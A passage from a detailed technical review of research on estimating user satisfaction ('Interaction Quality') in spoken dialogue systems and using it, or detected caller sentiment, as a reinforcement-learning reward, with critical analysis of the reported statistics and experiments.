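| Recurrent network | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Human raters | 0.69 | not given |

Ordinal regression, the two-level SVM and the hybrid model had a fuller set of inputs, some related to bus information. Removing those inputs seems to have lowered the 16-parameter SVM's score little, if at all. But differences of a few hundredths are hard to interpret. A linear-kernel SVM with all the automatic parameters scored 0.58 in the 2011 paper and 0.51 in the 2015 paper, both on calls from 2006, so the details of the test mattered about as much as the choice of method. Ultes later obtained only 0.44 for the 16-parameter SVM in a stricter test.

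The human figure matches the average of the three original raters' results in the 2015 paper, which compares each rater with the median label (0.74, 0.72 and 0.61). Each rater's own score helped determine that median, which gave the humans an advantage that no estimator had. A fourth person, whose score did not count towards the label, would probably have done worse.

The recurrent network received only single-exchange inputs, so its designers did not have to choose how many earlier exchanges to include. Rach and colleagues replaced the second turn of each call with a random turn labelled 1 and measured how long this disturbed the later estimates. The effect dropped clearly between the 9th and 12th turns. This fits earlier work with SVMs, in which a window of nine exchanges worked best, compared with the three used in the 16-parameter version.

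An estimator that supplies rewards for a new system also has to work on calls unlike those it was trained on. In 2015, Ultes and colleagues trained an SVM on the 2006 calls and tested it on the 2007 calls. Its UAR was 0.33, compared with 0.46 for an SVM trained and tested on 2007 calls. Training on 2007 and testing on 2006 gave 0.39, compared with 0.51 when both sets of calls were from 2006. Both results are clearly above 0.20, but the calls were to the same bus line and only a year apart. The higher scores in 2007 may explain part of the drop. When the researchers trained on the 2007 calls using only information about the system's actions, the UAR on the 2006 calls rose from 0.39 to 0.44, which suggests that the recogniser's results transferred less well, even between two versions of one system.

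## Training policies on estimated Interaction Quality, 2015–2017

The Ulm group first used the estimator to guide a rule-based policy. In *Quality-adaptive spoken dialogue initiative selection and implications on reward modelling* (2015), Ultes, Kraus and colleagues changed who led the dialogue according to the estimated IQ. When the system leads, it asks for one item at a time, such as the departure stop, and the caller answers only that. When callers lead, they say what they want in their own order, which is quicker if speech recognition works well and worse if it doesn't. Estimated IQ is a sensible basis for switching between the two because it reflects how the call has gone so far.

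With rules, a designer must decide what the system does at each score. The 2015 paper also outlined how reinforcement learning could make that decision instead, with IQ as the reward. This made sense only if dialogues with high scores also tended to succeed. The group found that 84.5% of dialogues with a high IQ had succeeded. Two years later, in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker took this as a sign that a policy trained on IQ would succeed about as often as one trained on task success.

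Precision is hard to judge without the overall success rate. If 80% of the dialogues had succeeded, predicting success every time would have given 80% precision. Precision also leaves out successful dialogues with low scores, which turned out to be common. Nobody had yet trained a policy to raise the score, and doing so could weaken the link between IQ and success.

### The first learned policies

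Ultes, Miehle and Minker set two conditions for accepting IQ as a reward. A policy trained on IQ should succeed about as often as one trained on success, since they assumed that callers are dissatisfied when they don't get what they wanted. It should also achieve a higher IQ than the policy trained on success.

They kept the form of the usual reward, R_TS, and replaced the check for success with a threshold:

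R_IQb = −T + 20 if the final estimated IQ is at least 4, and −T otherwise.

The experiment used the Let's Go bus line, whose calls had also supplied the estimator's training data. A simulated caller, trained on 1,275 real calls, gave the system a departure stop, a destination, a travel time and sometimes a bus number. It stayed on the line for at least five turns, the fewest in which a dialogue could succeed. The researchers trained five policies on each reward, with 1,000 dialogues per policy, and averaged the results over the last 200.

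| Reward used in training | Task success | AIQ | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final IQ of at least 4 | 56.3% ± 11.8 | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Task success | 45.4% ± 9.5 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 14.2 ± 1.4 |

Ultes and colleagues concluded that the results clearly met both conditions. They treated the difference in success as statistically insignificant, which suited the first condition, but they did not apply the same caution to the difference in AIQ. With the margins of error combined in the usual way, the gap in success is 10.9 points with a margin of about 15, and the gap in AIQ is 0.5 with a margin of about 0.7. Relative to its margin, the AIQ gap is no larger than the success gap.

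The AIQ also came from the same estimator that supplied the reward, so a higher AIQ can show that the policy learned what it was trained to do, but not that callers would be more satisfied. The authors acknowledged that measuring the effect on satisfaction would take experiments with real users.

Both AIQ values are very low. On average, the estimator rated even the better policies' dialogues between "unsatisfied" (3) and "extremely unsatisfied" (1). This may be partly because the figures come from training, when a policy still tries actions that may turn out badly. The dialogues were also long, and the rating rules make low scores more likely as a call goes on.

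The low average also limits how often the policy can have earned its 20 points. Every dialogue scores at least 1, and one that passes the threshold scores at least 4, so an average of 2.0 means that at most about a third of the dialogues passed. Since 56.3% of them succeeded, roughly two in five successful dialogues, or more, earned none of those points. A threshold reward also gives no credit for improvement below the threshold, such as raising a dialogue from 1 to 3, although most of the policy's dialogues seem to have been in that range.

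### A graded reward

Ultes had meanwhile moved to Cambridge, where he and eight colleagues ran the larger study that includes the two restaurant calls described at the start. They replaced the threshold with a sliding scale:

R_IQ = −T + 5(iq − 1)

Here iq is the estimated IQ at the end of the dialogue. A final score of 1 adds nothing and each further point adds 5, so a score of 5 adds 20, as much as a successful task adds under R_TS. Ultes and colleagues chose this range to match earlier work. The two restaurant calls, which receive 14 and 13 points under R_TS, receive 9 and −7 under R_IQ because their estimated final scores were 4 and 1.

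The trade-off between speed and thoroughness changes too. An extra question increases the expected reward under R_TS if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points, and under R_IQ if it raises the expected final score by more than 0.2. Success affects R_IQ only if it shows in the estimator's inputs.

The estimator scores every turn, but the reward uses only the last turn's score. Each IQ score covers the dialogue up to that turn, so the last one covers the whole dialogue. Summing the scores of all turns would have been worse because it favours long dialogues. For example, ten turns at 3 total 30, while five turns at 5 total only 25.

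Another option would have been to reward each change in the score as it happened, with 5(iq_t − iq_{t−1}) at turn t. Without discounting, these changes add up to

5(iq_T − iq_1)

The intermediate scores cancel, as they do in the reward shaping from Orange Labs. If every dialogue starts at 5, as the rating rules require, the total is always 20 points below the bonus in R_IQ. Both versions would then rank dialogues in the same order, but the second would penalise the policy at the turn where the score dropped. With R_IQ, the learning algorithm has to learn over many dialogues which earlier action caused a low final score.

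Because only the final score is used, one prediction also determines most of the reward. The estimator was within one point of the label for 89% of turns. An error of one point changes the reward by 5 points, as much as five extra turns, and most dialogues in Ultes and colleagues' simulations lasted between four and nine turns. They considered such an error, however, to have little impact. The learning algorithm averages over many dialogues, which limits the harm from random errors but not from errors that always favour the same kind of behaviour.

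The 89% figure probably also overstates accuracy late in a call, where accuracy matters most for the reward. Low scores are more common there, and the 2011 estimator made large errors far more often on low scores.

### From bus times to restaurants, hotels and laptops

Because the estimator's inputs were not specific to buses, Ultes and colleagues used it unchanged to train policies for five other systems, which covered restaurants and hotels in Cambridge, restaurants and hotels in San Francisco, and laptops. The Cambridge restaurant system had the fewest search criteria, with three (Let's Go had four), and a database of 110 restaurants. The San Francisco restaurant system had six criteria and 271 entries. The policies chose among 16 to 25 actions, depending on the system.

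The researchers used GP-SARSA to train each policy on 1,000 dialogues with simulated callers and tested it on another 100, at semantic error rates of 0%, 15% and 30%. They ran every combination with three random seeds, so each average covers 300 test dialogues.

The results table lists a sixth domain, TV, but the text mentions only five and doesn't describe it. Leaving TV out would make the IQ reward look slightly better, since it was the only domain where this reward significantly lowered success without noise. The averages below are calculated from the published results and weight all six domains equally.

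| Semantic error rate | Success, trained on R_TS | Success, trained on R_IQ | AIQ, R_TS | AIQ, R_IQ | Turns, R_TS | Turns, R_IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 3.11 | 3.42 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 15% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 2.71 | 3.28 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 59.5% | 55.2% | 2.47 | 2.87 | 8.2 | 7.5 |

Without errors, the IQ reward produced nearly the same success rate as a reward computed using the caller's goal, although its estimator was trained on only 200 calls about buses. The IQ reward led to higher AIQ in all 18 combinations of domain and error rate, significantly so in 16. Dialogues were shorter in 16 combinations, significantly so in nine. But success was significantly lower in four combinations, despite the higher AIQ, and significantly higher in none.

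Success fell sharply with noise under both rewards. This may be partly due to short training, since each policy had only a tenth of the simulated dialogues that GP-SARSA had needed in Gašić and Young's tests. The comparison between the two rewards is still fair because both policies trained on the same number of dialogues, but the gap could narrow or widen with more training.

Ultes and colleagues pointed out that the higher AIQ was expected, because only one of the two policies was trained to raise it. Shorter dialogues seem to account for much of the gain. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation between average length and AIQ is −0.97 for the policies trained on success and −0.96 for those trained on IQ. This doesn't prove that the estimator mostly measured dialogue length, because noise makes dialogues longer and worse. Still, if AIQ falls with length at the rate seen in the success-trained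 policies, shorter dialogues explain about half of the advantage of the IQ-trained ones.

Longer dialogues lower R_IQ in two ways. Each turn subtracts one point, and estimated Interaction Quality also tends to be lower in longer dialogues. R_TS has the same per-turn penalty, but its 20 points for success do not shrink as the dialogue gets longer. This would help to explain why the IQ-trained policies produced shorter dialogues.

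### Weaker success under noise

Ultes and colleagues gave two reasons for the lower success rates at higher error rates. One was that the new domains differed from the bus line, and they suggested that the gap in success grows with the difference. Their results don't support this if the number of search criteria is a fair measure of similarity between domains. Averaged over the three error rates, the IQ reward lowered success by 3 points for Cambridge restaurants, which have three criteria, and by 7 points for Cambridge hotels, which have five. These two domains are the closest to Let's Go by this measure, yet the average change was zero in the three domains with six criteria. The measure is crude, but the paper gives no other that would allow a better test.

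Their other explanation is more convincing. A successful dialogue full of recognition errors is unpleasant, so its IQ may be barely higher than that of a failed one. Noise would then limit how high satisfaction can get, and the reward would do little to favour success over failure when training the policy.

Suppose that on a clear line, successful dialogues end with an IQ of 4 and failed ones with an IQ of 2. Success then adds 10 points to R_IQ. On a noisy line, successful dialogues might end at 2 and failed ones at 1, so success adds 5 points. Suppose also that the system can ask an extra question that raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points, but the extra turn subtracts one point.

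| | Value of success | Expected gain from the question | Gain after the cost of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_IQ, clear line | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| R_IQ, noisy line | 5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| R_TS, either line | 20 | 3 | 2 |

With these invented numbers, a policy trained on R_IQ would stop asking the question on the noisy line, where misunderstandings are most common. The simulated dialogues fit this explanation. On average, IQ-trained policies produced dialogues about 0.2 turns shorter than success-trained policies did without noise, 1.0 turn shorter at a 15% error rate, and 0.7 turns shorter at 30%. But shorter dialogues could have other causes, and the authors did not test the explanation directly.

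They suggested combining success and satisfaction in one reward. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, tried this with the Cambridge restaurant system:

R_w = w · (20 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) · 5(iq − 1) − T

The weight w sets how much success counts. With w = 1 the formula is R_TS, and with w = 0 it is R_IQ. Ultes and Maier trained five policies on 3,000 dialogues each, using a version of GP-SARSA that learns for all the weights at once, so they could change w afterwards without retraining. The error rate was 15%, and the simulated caller was less cooperative than usual, mainly in that it volunteered less information.

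| Weight on success (w) | Task success | AIQ | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 2.58 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.34 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.96 | 7.5 |

Using the IQ reward instead of the success reward lowered the success rate from 90% to 78% here, but only from 86% to 85% in 2017, in the same domain and at the same error rate. The less cooperative caller is a plausible reason for the larger drop, since the policy has to ask for more of the information itself. But the amount of training and the learning algorithm also changed, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the caller.

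Ultes and Maier recommended a weight of 0.6, which recovered 10 of the 12 percentage points of task success lost under IQ alone and kept more than half of the gain in AIQ. They also tested a stricter version of the reward that gives no credit for a high IQ unless the task succeeds. At the same weight, the success rate was again 88% and AIQ rose to 2.54. They suspected that ignoring the IQ of failed dialogues had removed noise from the training signal.

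This gain is less certain than it looks. When w = 1, the strict and ordinary formulas are identical, yet the policies trained with the strict formula had an AIQ of 2.31, compared with 1.96 for those trained with the ordinary one. Each policy learns for all weights together, so the strict formula might have influenced its behaviour at w = 1 indirectly. If it didn't, two sets of training runs with the same reward can differ by more than the gain at w = 0.6.

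Both blended rewards also require a measure of task success, which is again a problem when the user's goal is unknown. A developer could estimate success as well, but that would add a second model that can be wrong.

According to the blending paper, success with the IQ reward declines as noise increases, domains differ more and users become less cooperative. The abstract of *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier, 2021), a journal article from the same year, still describes the success rates as similar. That description is fair for the noise-free simulations but too generous for the noisy ones.

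### Learning from paid callers

In the Cambridge study, Ultes and colleagues also tested the reward with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to phone the Cambridge restaurant system. The policies learned from these calls without a simulator. The experiment compared three rewards.

For the success reward, callers said at the end whether they had found all the information they were looking for. As in 2013, the researchers trained only on calls where this answer agreed with the objective check. For the IQ reward, the bus-trained estimator scored the call. For the third reward, callers rated their own satisfaction (US) from 1, "extremely unsatisfied", to 6, "very satisfied":

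R_US = −T + 5(US − 1)

The extra step on this scale gives the satisfaction reward a slightly larger range than the others. A very satisfied caller adds 25 points, while a successful task or an IQ of 5 adds 20. A rating of 4, "generally ok", adds 15.

The researchers trained two policies per reward, although one sentence in the paper refers to three trials. During training, they tracked success, estimated IQ and callers' satisfaction as moving averages over the previous 120 dialogues. The paper shows the results as curves, without final values or significance tests.

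Ultes and colleagues reported that policies trained with the IQ reward had the same success rate as those trained with the success reward, with a higher average IQ (AIQ) and slightly more satisfied callers. Policies trained on callers' own ratings also had a similar success rate and slightly better satisfaction.

The callers' ratings are the most valuable part of this experiment because they were the only measure of satisfaction that did not come from the estimator. They could have shown if a policy was raising its estimated IQ while annoying callers, but there was no sign of this. However, a slight difference between two pairs of policies could easily be due to chance, and the ratings came from calls in which the policies were still learning. The experiment makes it unlikely that the IQ reward did serious harm in this system, but it can't establish that callers preferred the result.

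The live test was also an easy one because it used the Cambridge restaurant system. In simulation, that system had the smallest gain in AIQ of all six domains, and the gain was significant at only one of the three error rates. A live test in one of the harder domains would have been more informative, because the two rewards produced larger differences there in simulation. It could have shown whether people noticed the estimated improvement, and whether success fell on real telephone lines as it did with simulated noise.

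Ultes and colleagues say in their abstract that they verified their findings with real users. The live calls show that a policy can learn from people with an estimator trained on a different task, but they don't verify the transfer to the other five domains, since no one called those systems.

The callers' own ratings worked as a reward, but these callers were paid and had to answer questions at the end. The estimator is still useful because it is meant for systems whose callers don't answer such questions.

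Ultes and colleagues acknowledge that IQ labels are more expensive than success labels, but point out that they needed only 200 annotated dialogues, while a success estimator based on a recurrent network typically needed 1,000. Counting dialogues understates the work of labelling IQ, because three experts scored every turn of the 200 calls, making 14,655 separate judgements. A success label takes one judgement per dialogue, though someone may still have to go through the whole call to make it. However, the group could reuse the bus-line labels for every new system without rating more calls. They also proposed reducing the initial labelling through active learning, which collects labels only where they would help most.

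## The recurrent estimator of 2019 and its effect on learned policies

The 2017 experiments did not show how much a policy gains from a more accurate quality estimator. In 2019, Ultes tested this by replacing the support vector machine (SVM) with a neural network that predicted Interaction Quality more accurately, then training policies with each estimator under the same conditions. The policies differed much less in performance than the estimators did in accuracy.

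### From counts to sequences

Eleven of the SVM's 16 parameters are counts, averages or shares, taken over the last three exchanges or the whole call, so they discard most of the order of events. If the recogniser rejects two inputs in a ten-turn call, the parameters at the tenth turn are the same whether the rejections came at turns 2 and 3 or at turns 5 and 6, although the caller has had longer to recover in the first case. A designer also has to choose the length of the window, and Rach and colleagues had objected that this choice affects accuracy considerably and that the right length is usually unknown and probably varies between systems.

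Ultes kept only the five parameters that describe a single exchange and trained the network to learn the rest. Each exchange becomes a list of numbers. The recogniser's status, for example, takes up three positions (success, no match and no input), with a 1 in the one that applies and a 0 in the other two.

A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer processes these lists from the first exchange to the last. After each one, it updates its hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises the call so far, and learned gates control how much of the old content it keeps. A second LSTM layer processes them from last to first, which makes the network bidirectional (a BiLSTM). The network joins the two states for each exchange into one, h, so the state for a rejected input at turn 3 also reflects what happened afterwards, such as whether the caller's next attempt succeeded.

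Because the network also reads backwards, Ultes treated every turn as the end of its own sequence, so that no score would depend on later turns. To score turn 10, the network receives exchanges 1 to 10 and returns a single score. A call of 24 turns, about the average in the bus data, thus yields 24 sequences.

The next step, called attention, decides how much each exchange counts. The network compares the state of the current exchange, t, with the state of every exchange t′ in the sequence and calculates a relevance value a for each. It then converts these values into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted sum of the states:

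α(t, t′) = softmax(σ(a(t, t′)))

l(t) = Σ α(t, t′) h(t′)

The output layer turns l(t) into five probabilities, one for each IQ score.

Attention can give more weight to the few exchanges that spoiled a call, but only to a limited degree if σ is the usual logistic function, which keeps every relevance value between 0 and 1. The largest weight can then be at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. In a ten-turn call, one exchange can get at most 23% of the total weight, compared with 10% if all count equally. Ultes does not report the learned weights, so it is hard to tell which exchanges the network weighted most heavily.

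He trained the estimator with cross-entropy loss, which ignores the order of the scores because it depends only on the probability that the network assigns to the correct one. For a turn labelled 5, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to 4 or to 1.

### Overlap between training and test data

Researchers usually tested IQ estimators by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled turns into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. This causes a problem when each turn stands for the whole call up to that point, because nearly identical sequences can fall in both the training and test sets. For example, exchanges 1 to 14 of a call are almost the same sequence as exchanges 1 to 15, and the two usually have similar labels because the rating rules normally allow a change of only one point per turn.

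If the turns are divided at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of a test turn's two neighbours is in the training data. A network can then score well by recognising a call from training and repeating the label. Ultes noticed this and ran a second test that kept all turns of a call in the same part of the data.

| Estimator | UAR, turns mixed | UAR, calls kept apart | Within one point, turns mixed | Within one point, calls kept apart |
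|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Rach and colleagues' network | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SVM with 16 parameters | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With mixed turns, all four new networks beat the human raters' 0.69, and Ultes called these results unrealistically high. The amount of training also suggests that they were. With mixed turns, the networks did best after about 100 passes through the data and would probably have kept improving. With separate calls, the two versions without attention did best after eight passes and the two with attention after 40. Further training presumably led them to memorise calls rather than learn anything that helped with new ones.

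The older estimators also scored about ten points lower when the training and test turns came from separate calls. The SVM does not process sequences, but its input counts change little from one turn to the next, so having turns from the same call in both sets would have raised its score too. Part of the drop could have another cause, since the mixed-turn scores come from the earlier papers and Ultes reimplemented both estimators for the stricter test. Still, 0.44 is a better guide than 0.55 to how accurate the SVM behind the 2017 policies was on unseen calls.

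The BiLSTM with attention had the highest UAR, and Ultes chose it to supply rewards. Its advantage over the SVM matters most for large errors, since an error of two points changes the reward by ten. The SVM was off by two points or more on 14% of turns, and the BiLSTM on 6%. However, these figures cover all turns of the bus calls, while the reward depends on the last turn of a dialogue about restaurants, hotels or laptops.

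It is less clear which part of the design produced the improvement. The simplest version, a forward LSTM without attention, reached 0.51, and adding both backward reading and attention raised the score by only 0.03, to 0.54. With 200 calls and no margins of error, a difference that small could be due to chance. Rach and colleagues' network also used LSTM layers but reached only 0.45. It had a different output stage and, at least originally, more inputs and a different training method, and Ultes did not test which of these differences explained the lower score. He also does not mention a separate set of calls for choosing the best version and deciding when to stop training. If he used the test results for both, the 0.54 is slightly too high.

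### Policies trained on three rewards

Ultes then compared three rewards: task success (R_TS), IQ estimated by the SVM, and IQ estimated by the BiLSTM. Both IQ rewards used the 2017 formula, −T + 5(iq − 1). The set-up otherwise followed the 2017 simulations, with the same error rates, the same amount of training and three random seeds for each combination. It omitted the TV domain, leaving five domains.

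The table gives his averages over the five domains. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the average R_TS that each set of policies would have earned, calculated from the success rate and the number of turns.

| Semantic error rate | Reward used in training | Task success | Turns | Average R_TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Task success | 0.98 | 5.76 | 13.8 |
| | IQ from the SVM | 0.98 | 5.50 | 14.1 |
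| | IQ from the BiLSTM | 0.98 | 5.47 | 14.1 |
| 15% | Task success | 0.92 | 7.13 | 11.3 |
| | IQ from the SVM | 0.89 | 7.06 | 10.7 |
| | IQ from the BiLSTM | 0.91 | 6.52 | 11.7 |
| 30% | Task success | 0.83 | 8.20 | 8.4 |
| | IQ from the SVM | 0.81 | 8.23 | 8.0 |
| | IQ from the BiLSTM | 0.82 | 7.66 | 8.7 |

The BiLSTM policies succeeded almost as often as the success-trained policies and needed fewer turns, so they earned more R_TS at every error rate, even though the success-trained policies were trained to maximise it. The success-trained policies therefore still had room to improve after 1,000 dialogues. A five-level score may be easier to learn from than a yes or no. However, the advantage in R_TS is at most 0.4 points and may not recur with other seeds.

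Success rates were also much higher than in 2017 with both rewards. In the same five domains at a 30% error rate, the success-trained policies rose from 58% to 83% and the SVM-trained ones from 53% to 81%. Ultes based the 2019 simulations on the settings of a published benchmark, which may account for some of the increase, but does not discuss it. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable in absolute terms.

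In the new simulations, the gap in success between these two groups of policies at that error rate shrank from five percentage points to between one and two, even with the old SVM. Lower success under noise had been the main weakness of the IQ reward, and little of it was left for the new estimator to correct.

### One significant difference in fifteen

In the abstract, Ultes credits the new estimator with "a higher robustness to noise", but in the results section he more cautiously describes this as a tendency. He also concludes that the BiLSTM policies matched or outperformed the SVM policies in all experiments.

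The BiLSTM policies had a higher success rate than the SVM policies in eight of the 15 combinations of domain and error rate, a lower rate in four and the same rate in three. If the two estimators were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The BiLSTM's largest loss was four percentage points, for San Francisco restaurants at a 15% error rate, and was not significant. Neither IQ reward led to significantly higher success than R_TS in any combination. Success was significantly lower than with R_TS in three combinations for the SVM and in two for the BiLSTM.

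Each of these success rates comes from 300 test dialogues. At a success rate of about 90%, the choice of test dialogues alone gives the difference between two such rates a standard error of about 2.4 points, and most of the differences between the two estimators are no larger than that. The dialogues also come from only three trained policies, so one poor training run can lower the success rate for a whole combination. A significance test that treats the 300 dialogues as independent would not account for this variation between training runs.

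Policies trained with the BiLSTM had a significantly higher success rate than those trained with the SVM in one combination, Cambridge hotels at a 15% error rate (93% against 89%). With 15 comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 54% if the estimators are equally good. This result also looks like a bad training run. The SVM-trained policies had an average estimated IQ (AIQ) of 2.88 over 7.26 turns, which gives an average reward of 2.1. The policies trained on task success had an AIQ of 2.90 over 6.28 turns, according to the same SVM, and would have received 3.2. The SVM-trained policies had therefore not learned their own reward well, and their low success rate is weak evidence about whether the SVM's scores were a good target.

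(The paper also marks significant differences in its averages over all domains, but these marks are hard to trust. At a 30% error rate they make 8.20 and 8.23 turns significantly different, but not 8.20 and 7.66. The pattern of marks matches the one for laptops, so it may be a copying error.)

The evidence on dialogue length is better. The BiLSTM policies had shorter dialogues than the SVM policies in 13 of the 15 combinations, a split that would be rare by chance, and three of the differences were individually significant. Their dialogues were also shorter than those of the success-trained policies in 14 combinations. Success hardly fell, so the BiLSTM policies don't seem to have shortened dialogues by giving up on many callers. The better estimator probably produced slightly more efficient policies, at least in simulation.

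Estimated satisfaction rose less with the BiLSTM, the better estimator. SVM-trained policies scored 0.3 to 0.4 AIQ points higher than success-trained ones, while BiLSTM-trained policies scored just under 0.2 points higher. Each estimator scored only its own policies and the success-trained ones, so these gains are on different scales and do not show which policy callers would prefer.

A large improvement in the estimator could have had a small effect on success for several reasons. Random errors in the SVM's scores may already have averaged out during training. Neither estimator detects whether the caller received the right information. And Ultes measured the improvement on bus calls, so some of it may have disappeared in the new domains.

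Ultes raised this last possibility himself, since what the network learns about the order of events could be specific to the bus line. The bus calls averaged 24 turns, while the simulated dialogues lasted between about five and ten. He took the policy results as clear evidence that the network generalises. Those results make a serious failure unlikely, because a badly misleading reward would have lowered success or lengthened the dialogues. But he had no IQ labels for the other domains, so he could not measure the network's accuracy in them.

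### Tests with people

Ultes acknowledged that no people took part in the 2019 experiments, but thought a different outcome with real users "rather unlikely", because the 2017 live test had already validated the general approach and he had changed only the estimator. This is a reasonable argument that the new policies would work acceptably over the phone, but a weak one that callers would prefer them to the old policies. The live test used only the Cambridge restaurant system, where the two estimators' success rates never differed by more than two points in simulation. The 2017 result carries over more safely when the new estimator changes a policy less, but then there is also less to gain from using it.

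Ultes and Maier published a 34-page journal article on the subject in 2021, separate from their paper on blended rewards. According to its abstract, the article covers the new estimator, the simulations and the transfer to other domains, and adds a policy learned from real users. They compared this policy with others trained on the users' own reports of satisfaction and success.

That would fill the gap if the new network supplied the reward for the live policy, but the abstract does not specify which estimator did. It describes the live test in almost the same words as the abstract of the 2017 paper by Ultes and colleagues, and the three rewards are the same. The article may therefore be reporting the 2017 calls again, in which case the SVM supplied the reward and the callers' ratings are not evidence about the network. If the calls were new, callers did rate a policy trained with the network's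 reward.

Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 abstract mentions experts scoring dialogues from the new policies. A few hundred such scores would have been the most direct check on the AIQ figures. They would also have shown whether the network was still the more accurate estimator on dialogues about hotels and laptops.

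## Rewards estimated from users' words and emotions

The Interaction Quality estimators of 2017 and 2019 had no information about what callers said or how they sounded. They could not distinguish a caller snapping "you already knew that!" from one calmly giving a departure time if the recogniser was equally confident in both cases. Two other projects gave the estimator some of this information, one mainly to detect annoyance and the other to eliminate the need for recognition statistics.

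### Detecting callers' sentiment

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, used 914 recorded calls to the Pittsburgh bus line and labelled the caller's sentiment turn by turn in 50 of them. Of the 517 turns, 253 were negative, 254 neutral and only 10 positive. "Negative" covered impatience and disappointment as well as anger. The annotators knew the whole history of the call but were told to judge the caller's behaviour and ignore the system's, so that the labels would not simply reflect how well the dialogue was going. Two annotators both labelled 37 recordings, with a κ of 0.74. This is well above the 0.31 for exact IQ scores, but choosing between effectively two categories is easier than choosing among five.

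The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used three kinds of input. The table gives the F1 score for each, which is high only if the detector finds most turns of a given type and raises few false alarms.

| Inputs | Number | What they describe | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | 20 | properties of the voice, such as loudness | 0.635 |
| Dialogue | 8 | interruptions, button presses, repetitions and restarts, in this turn and in the call so far | 0.596 |
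| Text | 164 | the words, weighted by how distinctive they are | 0.664 |
| All | 192 | | 0.686 |

Shi and Yu report that adding the dialogue inputs to the acoustic ones improved the detector significantly, based on 20 runs. But the score for the dialogue inputs alone varied by only about 0.001 between runs, which suggests that every run used the same 100 test turns and differed only in the classifier's random choices. If so, the significance test is little evidence of how the detector would do with other callers.

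The most informative dialogue input was the number of interruptions so far. Callers interrupted the system in about a third of their utterances, and not always out of annoyance. Shi and Yu observed that repeat callers tend to cut off long prompts. A policy could therefore improve the detected sentiment by keeping its prompts short, even for new callers who need the longer explanation.

### A reward at every turn

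Their standard reward gave 20 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 for every other turn. In the sentiment version, the detector's probabilities for the three labels replaced the fixed −1:

−5 P_neg − P_neu + 10 P_pos

The probabilities add up to 1, so this equals −1 − 4 P_neg + 11 P_pos. A turn that is certainly neutral loses one point, as before, and one that is certainly negative loses five. The penalty for a negative turn applies immediately, unlike the penalty for a low final score in R_IQ.

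In one of their simulated dialogues, the system asks where the caller wants to go, gets an answer, and asks again. The second question receives a reward of −4.01, meaning the detector estimated the probability of negative sentiment at about 75% or more. The system then asks for the departure point, which the caller has also already given, and loses another 2.5 points under an extra rule for repeated questions. The dialogue's total reward is 11.49, compared with 16 under the standard reward.

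A turn rated positive with full certainty would earn 10 points, half as much as completing the task, so a policy might learn to prolong pleasant conversations. This risk was probably small here because the training data had so few positive examples. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, later guarded against the same problem by shifting their emotion reward so that it was zero for a satisfied user and negative for a neutral or dissatisfied one.

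### Giving a simulated caller feelings

Shi and Yu trained their policies on a simulated caller that communicated in general types of response, without speech or sentences. The caller needed a bus from one place to another at a certain time, and in 10% of cases it responded with meaningless noise when it should have given information. To simulate the caller's sentiment, they counted how often the system had asked each question so far, searched real calls for a turn with the same counts, and copied that turn's eight dialogue inputs. The detector then computed the sentiment from these eight inputs alone, although they had given the lowest F1 score.

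Only 36% of simulated turns matched a real one. Shi and Yu tried three ways to fill the gaps and repeated the training 20 times for each.

| Reward | Turns without a match | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, random samples | sentiment of a random real turn | 93.8% |
| Sentiment, repetition penalty | −2.5 for a repeated question, otherwise −1 | 94.1% |
| Sentiment, repetition and interruption penalties | as above; any interruption costs one more point | 94.3% |

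All three sentiment rewards led to shorter dialogues and significantly higher success than the standard reward. The best policy also learned faster, reaching 60% success after about 5,000 dialogues, compared with 55% for the standard reward. The final gain of 1.9 percentage points removed a quarter of the failures.

It is less clear that detecting sentiment produced the gain. The version with random samples achieved most of it, although almost two-thirds of its turns had no match and received a reward unrelated to what the policy had just done. Even random sentiment raises the average penalty per turn, because a turn with detected sentiment nearly always loses more than one point. A flat penalty of two points per turn might have shortened the dialogues and sped up learning just as well, but Shi and Yu did not test one. The repetition penalty doesn't need a detector either, because a designer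 could write it by hand as a rule.

Raising this penalty from 2.5 to 5 points made little difference, but raising it to 10 sharply reduced the success rate. The researchers suggest that the policy then gave too much weight to repetitions and too little to the real sentiment samples. The size of the penalty offers a more direct explanation. Success is worth 30 points more than failure, so, ignoring discounting, a penalty of 2.5 makes repeating a question worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 8 percentage points. With a penalty of 10, it has to raise it by more than 33. But when the caller has just made a noise, the system has to ask again, and a penalty this large can keep the policy from learning to do so. The researchers had set the penalty themselves and could lower it when success fell, but a learned estimator that penalized repeated questions too heavily would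 be harder to correct.

Shi and Yu measured success and dialogue length but did not report whether sentiment improved, and no real callers tried the policies. They also say their method, unlike Interaction Quality (IQ), needs no manual labelling of rewards. This is true only once the detector exists, and an IQ estimator also needs no manual labelling once it exists.

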